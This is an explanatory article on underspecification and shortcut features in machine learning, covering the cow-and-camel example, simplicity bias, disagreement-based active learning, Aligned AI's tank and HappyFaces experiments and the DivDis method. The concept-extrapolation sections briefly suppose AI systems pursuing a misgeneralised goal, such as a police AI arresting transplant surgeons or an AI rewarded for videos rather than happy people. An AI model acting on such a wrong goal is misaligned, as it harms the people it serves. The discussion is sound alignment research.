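# Finding several predictive features in one dataset and generating inputs on which they conflict

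## How one dataset can support several explanations

In supervised machine learning, a program fits a rule to labelled examples and uses it to predict the labels of new ones. The examples often contain several features, or properties of the input, that could each predict the label, and the trained model may use any of them. Its accuracy on similar examples does not show which ones it uses. Researchers have built methods that recover the alternative rules and then find or generate inputs on which those rules give different answers. A person who labels a few of these inputs can see what the model learned and correct it.

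Suppose that a training set holds 100 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 100 photographs of camels, all on sand. A classifier could sort the photographs by animal or by background, and either rule would label all 200 correctly. A rule that fits the labelled data is called a hypothesis, and in practice each hypothesis is one trained classifier. Cows and camels are the running example in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022).

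| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 100 photographs. Animal rule: cow. Background rule: cow. | No photographs. Animal rule: cow. Background rule: camel. |
| **Camel** | No photographs. Animal rule: camel. Background rule: cow. | 100 photographs. Animal rule: camel. Background rule: camel. |

The two rules conflict only in the cells with no photographs. A cow on sand is therefore an ambiguous input, one on which hypotheses that agree on the training data give different predictions. A label for one such photograph is enough to decide between the rules. If the label is "cow", the background rule is wrong, and the background was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training labels but is not what the designers meant the model to use. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the designers intended. Someone sorting the same 200 photographs by terrain would have made the same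 two piles, and for that person the animal would be the shortcut.

The number of unseen cases grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose k binary features agree on every labelled example. They have 2^k possible combinations of values, but the training set contains only the two in which all features point to the same label. In each of the other 2^k − 2 combinations, at least two features point to different labels. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call these combinations disagreement groups and the share of new data that falls into them the mix rate.

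If k = 3, the features could be animal, background and weather, with every cow in the dataset on grass under cloud and every camel on sand in sunshine. The dataset then contains two of the eight possible combinations, and the other six are ambiguous. In each of those six, one feature predicts one label and the other two predict the other. For a photograph of a cow on sand in sunshine, the animal rule predicts "cow" and the background and weather rules predict "camel". For a camel on grass under cloud, the predictions are reversed. If the first photograph is labelled "cow", only the animal rule fits. If it is labelled "camel", the background and weather rules both fit, and telling them apart requires a second photograph on which they disagree. With ten features, 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations are ambiguous.

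### Why held-out data does not choose

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this condition its usual name. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Lee and colleagues express the same idea as a set. Let F be all the functions a model could represent, and let L(f) be the risk of a function f, its average loss on the training distribution. The ε-optimal set is

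F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

for some small ε. The animal rule and the background rule both belong to it, even at ε = 0.

Practitioners normally choose between models by testing them on held-out examples, which they set aside from the same source before training. This test can barely distinguish between functions in the ε-optimal set. If the loss is the error rate, each function is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. When two functions disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2ε of inputs. At ε = 0.001, a held-out set of 1,000 photographs contains on average no more than two on which the functions disagree. At ε = 0 it contains none. For example, both rules would score 1,000 out of 1,000 on another thousand photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand.

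Whether a larger dataset would help depends on why the informative cases are missing. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons. Some combinations can occur in the source but haven't appeared in the sample yet. If one photograph in a thousand breaks the pattern, a random sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing no exception, but a longer search will find one. Other combinations never occur in the source, so a larger sample won't include them either. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any method limited to such data has, in the worst case, an expected error at least half as large as the greatest disagreement between two hypotheses that fit. This is because, whichever hypothesis the method returns, the other might have been the true one and the data would have looked the same.

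They also trained convolutional networks on 60,000 images whose labels could be predicted from either shape or colour. Each image showed three handwritten digits, and the ink colour tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited a single digit in an image, the networks' answers differed from the labels implied by the digits' shapes on 26% of edits. Labels computed from colour alone differed from the shape labels at the same rate.

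D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect without planting a shortcut. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed between runs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a set of familiar objects photographed in varied settings, two copies gave different answers for 50.9% of the images, compared with 24.5% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object. This is good evidence that models with nearly equal test scores can behave differently. It is weaker evidence that they rely on different features,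 because models that misclassify a quarter of ordinary images can disagree in many ways, and the scores do not identify what each copy relied on.

A shortcut can also score higher than the intended rule, and D'Amour and colleagues distinguish that failure from underspecification, where the two tie. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may have carried some of the doctors' judgment that the rest of the image did not contain, in which case the most accurate model on that data would have to use it. In the cow photographs, by contrast, the intended rule already scores as high as any rule can, but nothing in the training procedure favors it over the shortcut.

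Across many models, accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy elsewhere tend to rise together, so one could object that this ambiguity matters little in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this pattern can be an artefact of pooling very different test examples into one average. To measure how much ambiguity a dataset contains, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes counting how many distinct models one can train under constraints that keep them different. It treats a high count as a reason to trust any single one of them less.

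### Complete and incomplete correlation

Two features are completely correlated if they agree on every labelled training example, and incompletely correlated if they disagree on some. Which remedies can work depends on whether the correlation is complete.

If five of the 100 cows stand on sand instead, the background rule scores 195 out of 200 and the animal rule still scores 200. That gap of 2.5 percentage points may be too small to affect which rule the model learns, but giving each of the five exceptions twenty times its normal weight widens it. The total weight becomes 295, of which the background rule gets 195 right, so its weighted accuracy drops to 66%. Daniels and colleagues point out that most established remedies for shortcuts are variations on this reweighting. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains for the combination of label and shortcut that currently has the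 worst loss. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a first model, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again.

When two features are completely correlated, the training data contains no exceptions to give extra weight to, and the first model in JTT makes no errors that reveal the shortcut. Lee and colleagues show this on MNIST-CIFAR, a test in which each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a colour photograph from CIFAR. In their training data, a zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, and the model was meant to use the photograph. On new images that mixed the pairs freely, ordinary training, Group DRO and JTT all did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers included enough mixed pairs in the training data, the problem became closer to an ordinary one and the older methods' accuracy recovered.

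In real datasets, the correlation between predictive features tends to be incomplete. Lee and colleagues mention chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A hospital could in principle find the untreated patients and give them more weight in training, but it would first have to know that a model might rely on the drain.

### Why training picks the easy feature

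In the MNIST-CIFAR images, the digit and the photograph fit the labels equally well, yet networks consistently learn to use the digit. This is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the feature that is easiest to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this directly by training four image architectures on the joined images and then scrambling one half at a time. Scrambling the digits shuffled the outputs, while scrambling the photographs had no effect on them, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

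The paper's synthetic data suggest that the digit's slight advantage as a predictor doesn't fully explain why the models relied on it. In those data, the features differ in how many straight cuts a classifier needs to separate the classes, and scrambling only the simplest feature brought every model down to chance.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) suggests that the extreme case can arise because, when the simple features already classify the training set perfectly, the network in effect loses the others, including any traces of them in its random starting weights. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes a common weakness in the evidence, which is that demonstrations use half-artificial images such as these because nobody has a general definition of a "feature", and the two features in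 a joined image are at least obvious.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof for one small case, in which each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The true label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, written −x₁x₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third value, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. All other values are noise. A network can use the shortcut with a single weight, but to compute XOR it must combine x₁ and x₂, because neither alone gives any information about the label.

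The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow the weights through three stages:

1. Within a very short time, each unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as that unit's weight in the output layer. From then on the two reinforce each other.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but the extra push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this stage the network's answer is x₃ on almost every input.
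3. The network now classifies the large majority of examples correctly and by a wide margin, and the loss function produces almost no gradient for such examples. The exceptions still produce one, but there are too few of them, and the XOR weights nearly stop growing.

As d increases, the network relies on the shortcut, so its accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 where it does not, which is worse than guessing. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would, up to small factors, have been enough to learn XOR.

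The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so it covers only complete or nearly complete correlations. The paper's simulations with fixed λ used d = 100. With enough exceptions, some units learned XOR around step 500 while others kept the shortcut. In a separate analysis of an idealised single unit, the XOR weight grows at the rate R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when one example in ten is an exception, 0.09 at one in a hundred, and 0.014 at one in a thousand. As λ approaches zero, so does the rate, and the time needed to learn the intended feature grows without bound. These results are not a theorem about large image models, but they give a concrete reason why a network might never learn the second feature, even though it could represent it.

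It also explains why training several networks from different random seeds is a poor way to collect alternatives. The seed changes the starting weights but not which feature is quicker to learn, and the theorem holds for nearly all starting weights. Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-CC (CC for complete correlation), a dataset in which every waterbird appears on a water background and every landbird on a land background. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8% worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst. Using a few extra labels to keep the better of the two gave only 36.0%, because both networks had learned to classify the background instead of the bird.

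This seems to conflict with the result for the 50 ResNets, whose behaviour did vary with the seed. Both findings are probably right, but about different situations. When one feature is much easier to learn than the rest, every seed leads to it, but the seed can affect which feature a network learns if several are about equally easy. D'Amour and colleagues argue that networks differing only in their seed can encode different shortcuts. Models may also combine features. On a toy problem with three equally predictive inputs, Lee and colleagues found that each independently trained model used a roughly equal mix of all three, so a committee of such models would disagree little.

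### Choosing questions by disagreement

Older work explains how to choose among a varied set of hypotheses once one has it. In 1982 Tom Mitchell described the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with every label so far. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, which finds the unlabelled input on which competing hypotheses disagree most and asks a person to label it. The method then discards every hypothesis that gave the wrong answer and repeats the process with the rest. Choosing inputs to label in this way is a form of active learning.

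If each label has two possible values, telling N hypotheses apart takes at least log₂ N labels in the worst case, rounded up to a whole number. This is because n questions have at most 2^n different sequences of answers, and each hypothesis needs its own sequence. A learner achieves this minimum when every question splits the remaining hypotheses evenly. Eight hypotheses become four, then two, then one after three labels, and 1,024 hypotheses take ten labels. A lucky answer to an uneven question can let the learner finish sooner, but no strategy can guarantee fewer labels. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove the same lower bound for interventions on causal models. If each question separates only one hypothesis from the rest, the learner may need N − 1 labels.

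The rarer the ambiguous inputs are, the greater the gain over labelling at random. If one new photograph in a hundred shows an animal on the wrong background, a person labelling at random needs to label 100 photographs on average to reach one that helps. A committee containing both rules can identify such a photograph immediately, because the two rules disagree on it.

Much of the saving, though, comes from keeping the list of hypotheses short. In the three-feature example, two labels are always enough to choose among the animal, background and weather rules. But the six unseen combinations can be labelled in any way without contradicting a training photograph, so 2^6 = 64 rules fit the data perfectly, including odd ones such as "cow if at least two of the three features say so". Choosing among all 64 takes log₂ 64 = 6 labels, one for each unseen combination, because a learner that gives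 every rule equal weight can't use the label of one combination to predict another.

A short list of explanations may leave out the right one. Khanzadeh and colleagues built a procedure that edits images, records the network's responses, discards the explanations they contradict, and stops once no permitted edit can distinguish between those that remain. If the true explanation was on the list at the start, every remaining explanation is guaranteed to match it on all permitted edits. On the coloured digits, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. When a network bypassed an internal unit on which every listed explanation depended, the guarantees about that unit could fail without any visible sign. Twenty extra random edits exposed 69% of those guarantees as false, so random checks are an easy precaution after the procedure has finished.

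Mitchell's version space also has trouble with noise, because a single wrong label eliminates the correct hypothesis. The usual fix is to keep every hypothesis that fits nearly as well as the best one. Many different models can explain the same data almost equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film of conflicting testimonies. The set of such models is called the Rashomon set. *REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) defines it as all hypotheses whose loss is at most (1 + ε) times the smallest achievable loss. The ε-optimal set is nearly the same, but uses an absolute threshold instead of a relative one.

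Nguyen and colleagues use the entire Rashomon set as the committee. They work with small decision trees, where the loss includes a penalty for each leaf and a recent algorithm can list every near-optimal tree. After each new label, they list the trees again, give the better-fitting ones more weight, and query the input on which the weighted vote is most evenly divided. Across 20 datasets, their method typically needed less than half as many labels as random selection to reach the same share of the attainable improvement. On synthetic labels from a linear rule, which trees approximate poorly, every tree-based committee did worse than random selection, though theirs did better than the others. The method's advantage also disappeared when 45% of the labels were flipped.

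Such a list is not feasible for neural networks, because their ε-optimal sets are far too large. Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by treating two functions as the same if they agree on a fixed set of unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution, called target data. With n such inputs and two labels, there are at most 2^n functions to distinguish, which is still too many to train one by one. Methods for neural networks therefore train only a handful of hypotheses and force them to differ.

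## The tank detector and the HappyFaces images

According to an old story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted every photograph correctly, including ones the researchers had held back from training, but did no better than chance on a new batch. Somebody eventually noticed that the tank photographs had all been taken in one kind of weather and the photographs of empty forest in another, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

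*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story going back to 1992, concludes that the incident probably never happened. The versions disagree about which photographs were sunny. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus put the tanks in sunshine in 1992, and Neil Fraser put them under cloud in 1998. In Marvin Minsky's version, one roll of film came out darker than the other because of how the laboratory developed it. The essay traces the story's probable origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. One Army-sponsored project from that time resembles the story, but its researchers filtered out each image's overall brightness, so their classifier may have been unable to make the mistake.

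The company Aligned AI later reproduced this mistake on purpose. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman describe collecting photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, the reverse of the pairing in the Fraser passage they quote. They then fine-tuned CLIP, a general-purpose image model, by continuing its training on these photographs. When they ranked 30 of the training photographs by the resulting classifier's confidence that they showed tanks, the tanks and forests separated perfectly.

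To simulate use in the field, they ran the classifier on an unlabelled collection of similar images in which tanks and bright weather were less correlated. In a random sample of 30, the classifier no longer divided the images cleanly, and more photographs without a tank fell on the "tank" side.

The company's algorithm then used the unlabelled images to find a second hypothesis about what the labels meant, and a classifier that applied it. To show the difference, Leask and colleagues picked out the two images on which the classifiers disagreed most. The first classifier labelled one image as a tank and the second labelled it as a forest, while the other image got the reverse labels. Both images were selected from the unlabelled collection, not generated, so no such pair would have been available if every tank in that collection had stood in sunshine.

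If the first classifier relied on brightness and the second on tanks, the pair should consist of a bright, empty forest and a tank in poor light. The first classifier would label the empty forest as a tank, and anyone looking at the picture could see the mistake and guess that brightness caused it. But photographs of different scenes may also differ in their sky, shadows or season, and any of these could have separated the training photographs too. Leask and colleagues knew what to look for because they had planted the bias themselves. Testing brightness alone would require a counterfactual, such as a copy of the same photograph with only the light changed.

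The post reports that the second classifier sorted the unlabelled images correctly, but it gives no accuracy figures and no algorithm. A reader asked for technical details, saying they did not know what to take from the post without them, and the reply said a paper was coming. The group published an algorithm called ACE in 2025. On its own, the post shows that the idea can work on one planted shortcut, but not how often it works.

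### Asking which concept was meant

The idea predates the company. Arbital, an online collection of explanatory articles, used the tank story to introduce a proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. In the proposal, an inductive ambiguity is a case where more than one fairly simple concept fits the training data. In the tank photographs, the user could have meant "camouflaged tanks", "sunny days" or "bright pixels", and "bright pixels" is by far the simplest. A person might notice all three and ask which one the user meant, or make new pictures that fit some of the concepts but not others. The proposal is to build a system that does the same, instead of assuming that the simplest concept is the right one.

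Ordinary active learning might not be enough. Arbital describes a system that already classifies images by brightness and queries the user to find the exact threshold. It shows the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user, who doesn't know what is going on, labels them all "not a tank", and the system learns to classify only very bright images as tanks. Every label is correct, yet the system ends up with a more precise version of the wrong rule. A committee that contained both the brightness rule and the tank rule would avoid this, because the two rules disagree on dark tanks and bright forests and the user would be asked to label those, but it is difficult to get the tank rule onto the committee.

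Arbital lists several approaches without testing them. One is to block the concept the system has already learned and see whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same labels. Another is to generate random examples of the learned concept and check whether a second program can distinguish them from the real training examples. If the learned concept is only "bright", most of the generated images will contain no tank, and the second program can detect that they lack something the real examples share.

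In a comment on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the main obstacle was a lack of ability. He argued that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications of an unfamiliar image, so the question was whether it would be motivated to ask. This may well be true of a system that has some knowledge of its users, but a classifier trained only on pixels and labels has none, so the problem of finding the second concept remains for image models.

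### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* turned this problem into a test with a score. Each image shows a face, either smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. There are three datasets:

- In the labelled dataset, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has the word "SAD", so expression and text are completely correlated.
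- The unlabelled dataset contains all four combinations of expression and text. The benchmark varies the mix rate, the share of images in which the two conflict.
- The validation dataset contains equal numbers of all four combinations. The company also kept back a test set with a similar composition.

A method must use the first two datasets to produce two classifiers, one for expression and one for text, without being told which combination an unlabelled image shows. Neither feature counts as the shortcut, since the designers might have wanted to recognise emotions or to extract text. Once both classifiers exist, a person can choose between them by labelling a single smiling face marked "SAD". Aligned AI points out that this uses the person's time better than asking for a label whenever an image looks unfamiliar, because that one label also determines how to classify the other conflicting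 images.

The benchmark has two scores. The first is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate, and the second is average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Low mix rates are harder because fewer of the unlabelled images show the features in conflict. At 10%, 100 of every 1,000 do, and at 0%, none do.

The company compared two versions of its own method, unpublished at the time, with DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues. DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%. The best results the company reported were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over the whole range. These scores are less impressive than they look because, as the company notes, a method can score 0.75 by mostly random behaviour. For example, if both classifiers classify by the word alone, then on the balanced validation images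 one scores 100% as a text classifier and the other scores 50% as an expression classifier. The average is 75%, although the method has not separated the text from the expression. A score of 0.925 is 70% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score, and 0.903 is about 61% of the way.

One reader objected that the task looked more like clustering, in which a program sorts unlabelled data into groups by resemblance. The program could sort the images into four groups and find the two that also appear in the labelled data. It could then label one of the remaining groups "happy" and the other "sad" to get one classifier, and swap the labels to get the other. The reader did not expect this to win, since the sorting step ignores the labels, but the objection shows that the format reveals the number of features, so a method can be designed to look for exactly two. The labelled images also fit two other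 rules, "happy if the face and the word both indicate it" and "happy if either does", which the benchmark ignores.

Another question was how to stop people from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. The answer was that such cropping would be cheating, because it relies on a person's knowledge of what the features are. A commenter replied that anyone buying a safety product would want its makers to use such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed, and said it meant the benchmark as a toy model of a monitoring tool, which would help engineers when features unexpectedly stopped being correlated after deployment.

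In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview by Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Armstrong, one of the researchers behind the tank experiment, discussed how many features a dataset can have. He described images that show one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds. It is useful to separate the top digit from the bottom one if the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, and to separate the halves of a digit if they include digits assembled from mismatched halves. In his view, the unlabelled data determines which alternatives are worth considering.

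### When a concept comes apart

HappyFaces is a small example of what the company calls model splintering, in which the features behind a concept stop occurring together and the old definition no longer works. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, explain it with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always followed. Heart surgery made it possible to stop a heart without those effects, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. The remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a value or a goal, Franklin and colleagues call this value extrapolation, and they apply it to agents that pursue the wrong goal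 in new surroundings.

Sometimes a concept can reasonably be extended in more than one way. Armstrong's example is temperature, which now means both a quantity in physics and the sensation of hot or cold. He therefore wants a system to generate several candidate extrapolations. For current image classifiers, it can then ask a person to choose. He told Filan that asking a person is only a stopgap that will ultimately fail for more capable systems, though people often mistake it for the main part of the approach. He said the harder problem is making sure the right extrapolation is among the candidates.

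A system could also avoid choosing by adopting a cautious mixture of the candidates. Suppose that an AI trained on videos of happy people cannot tell whether its goal is happy people, with reward R₁, or videos of them, with reward R₂. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the two and maximising

log R₁ + log R₂

If the AI has ten units of resources and each unit adds one unit of either reward, an even split gives log 25, or about 3.2. A nine-to-one split gives log 9, or about 2.2, and spending everything on one goal gives minus infinity. The AI would therefore make many videos and also make people happy.

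Filan doubted that this would work when the candidates are direct opposites. Suppose that someone has always wanted a high bank balance. One extrapolation is that they will keep wanting one, and another is that they will want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain, a growing public record of transactions, reaches a certain length. Both fit the person's past behaviour, but they conflict completely beyond that length. Because the blockchain reaches a new record length almost every day, he also asked whether concepts are splintering all the time.

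Armstrong agreed that they are, but said that a system needs only some acceptable extrapolations, not every possible one. He called the cautious mixture a placeholder and conceded that it does not really work for strictly opposed values. In the blockchain case, he said, a system should ignore sudden reversals unless something in a person's behaviour points to one. When Filan pressed him on how to program this, he suggested averaging over many extrapolations, since for each one that reverses a preference, another makes it, say, twice as strong. Filan replied that a preference and its exact opposite average to zero, which would leave the system indifferent.

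The result depends on the choice of extrapolations and their weights. If the original preference has strength 1, an equal average of the unchanged, reversed and doubled versions is 2/3, so the preference weakens but does not disappear. Filan suggested the approach needs a prior, an initial judgment of how plausible each extrapolation is. Armstrong would base it on simplicity and on what people say about how their values should change. This seems reasonable for bank balances, but it means unlabelled data alone cannot determine which alternatives matter.

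Filan also questioned whether lessons from image classifiers would carry over to a much more powerful AI, which might bring problems that did not arise with the images. Armstrong replied that he was using simple cases to develop a theory and did not plan to scale up the image method. He would trust the theory with a powerful system only if it was solid in its own right. He acknowledged that no theory yet showed that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail.

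He has since returned to the subject under the name value generalisation, most recently in a series of posts that includes Armstrong (2026), *Value generalisation Theory of Change*. Another post in the series, *Value generalisation 2*, argues that standard classifiers still fail at the first step, detecting that an input does not fit what they learned. It also describes an informal test of the language model Claude Fable 5, based on the story that Diogenes held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped. When the prompt described the chicken only as a small, pale and stupid fellow, the model accepted that he was human and did not ask whether he might be a chicken. A commenter objected that Plato's audience could see the bird, while the model had only a short description.

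## DivDis: two statistically independent classifiers and a few extra labels

DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, has two stages. It first trains two or more classifiers on the same labels, penalising any statistical relation between their answers on new images. A person then labels a few images to choose between the classifiers. Lee and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in February 2022 and the final one a year later, so its results come from the networks of those years.

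The user supplies two sets of images. One has labels, such as the 200 photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The other is target data from the conditions in which the classifier will be used, so it may include cows on sand. The user chooses how many classifiers to train but doesn't specify which features to look for.

### Training the heads

Each classifier is a head, one of several output layers on a shared network. The shared part turns an image into a list of numbers, and each head weighs those numbers in its own way to reach a prediction. Nearly all the experiments use two heads. Each training step works as follows:

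1. Draw a batch of labelled images and a batch of target images, and run both through the network.
2. On the labelled batch, compute each head's cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the head gives the correct label a high probability.
3. On the target batch, compute the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
4. Also on the target batch, compare the share of images that each head assigns to each class with an expected share, p(y), that the user sets in advance.
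5. Adjust the network to reduce a weighted sum of the three quantities.

For heads f₁ to f_N, the sum is

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms. A step costs roughly twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, because the network processes two batches.

Lee and colleagues observed this on a toy problem in which the inputs are points on a plane and either coordinate predicts the label. For about the first 100 steps, the cross-entropy fell and the mutual information rose, because both heads were learning the same rule. After that, the mutual information fell too, as the heads came to rely on different coordinates.

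### Why independence and not opposition

Let p(a, b) be the share of target images for which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b, and let p(a) and p(b) be each head's overall shares. The mutual information is

I = Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

summed over all pairs of answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose that each head predicts "cow" for half of the target images and "camel" for the other half:

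| | Both "cow" | Both "camel" | First "cow", second "camel" | First "camel", second "cow" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads always agree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Heads always disagree | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Heads are independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The product p(a) p(b) is 0.25 in every cell. When the heads always agree, the two occupied cells each contribute 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.25), for a total of ln 2, or 0.693. When they always disagree, the other two cells are occupied and the total is the same. In both cases, the first head's answer determines the second's. When the heads are independent, each logarithm is ln 1 = 0, and one head's answer gives no information about the other's.

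Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information between the heads' predictions rather than reward the heads for disagreeing as often as possible, because two heads can disagree on every target image while using the same feature. If one head predicts "cow" whenever it detects grass and the other predicts "camel", they disagree completely, but both are classifying the background. Mutual information gives this reversed copy the same penalty as an exact copy. The labelled photographs prevent the reversal on images that resemble them, but a network might still reverse its answers on target images that look different for some other reason, such as a different camera.

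A head that predicts "cow" for every target image avoids the mutual information penalty, since a constant answer reveals nothing about any other head's predictions. The third term, L_reg, discourages this by penalizing each head according to how far its predicted class proportions are from p(y). If p(y) is half and half, a head that always predicts "cow" incurs a penalty of ln 2. Lee and colleagues suggest copying p(y) from the training labels when the user expects similar proportions in the target data.

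The cow photographs show how the terms work together. Suppose that a quarter of the target images fall into each combination of animal and background. The training labels settle the answers for cows on grass and camels on sand, and each head is free to classify the other two combinations as it likes. That leaves four possible rules: the animal rule, the background rule, "cow if both features indicate it" and "cow if either does". With p(y) at half and half, the penalties for some of the possible pairs are:

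| Rules used by the two heads | Target images on which they agree | Mutual information | Class-share penalty, both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, background | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Background, background | 100% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Animal, "either" | 75% | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| "Both", "either" | 50% | 0.085 | 0.262 |

The animal and background rules are the only pair among the four rules that brings both penalties to zero. The last pair disagrees just as often, so counting disagreements alone would not distinguish the two pairs.

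### Three ways to choose a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose between the trained heads.

The first is to label the most disputed inputs. For each target image, the program adds up the differences between the heads' predicted probabilities, then ranks the images by that total. A person labels the top few, and the program keeps the head that classifies them most accurately. With two heads, a single label can be enough, but most of the experiments used 16 labels, which makes the choice less sensitive to an odd image or a mistake by a generally good head.

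A person can also label target images at random. This takes more labels, but the labelling can happen before training, because the choice of images doesn't depend on the heads. Lee and colleagues give a formula for how many random labels are enough. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, a person needs

m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best head and the next best. For two heads, 95% confidence and a gap of 50 percentage points, the answer is 36. If the gap is only 10 points, it is 877, although in that case choosing the wrong head also does less harm. On the MNIST-CIFAR images, 32 random labels were enough to find the better head, while one label was enough when the program chose the image.

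The third way needs no new labels. A technique called Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the regions that most influenced a prediction, and a person can compare the heads' maps for a training image. On MNIST-CIFAR, the two heads gave the same answer for a training image, but one map highlighted the digit and the other highlighted the vehicle. Anyone who knew the label was meant to describe the vehicle could choose the second head from that one image. If a dataset already has outlines of its objects, a program could use them to automate the comparison. Heat maps are less useful when two features occupy the same part of the image. In the tank photographs, for example, a map centred on the tank could mean that the classifier recognised the tank's shape or only its brightness.

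If all three methods select the same head, they give the same final accuracy and differ only in how much labelling a person has to do.

### Waterbirds and MNIST-CIFAR

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenery. Seabirds such as gulls and pelicans count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either an ocean or lake or a forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists the number of images in each group:

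| | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |

(An appendix by Lee and colleagues has the two kinds of bird the wrong way round.)

Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network on these images. Its average accuracy on test images, weighted to match the training set, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. To make the correlation complete, Lee and colleagues removed the 240 training images with mismatched backgrounds, which left 4,555 labelled images in the new dataset, Waterbirds-CC. They used the validation images, without their labels, as target data.

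This choice of target data helps DivDis considerably. Half of the validation images show a bird on the wrong background, so the bird and the background are almost exactly independent, as the mutual information term requires. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set to get enough images of the rare groups, and they warn that a typical validation set would be a random slice of the training data. For Waterbirds-CC, such a slice would contain no birds on the wrong background.

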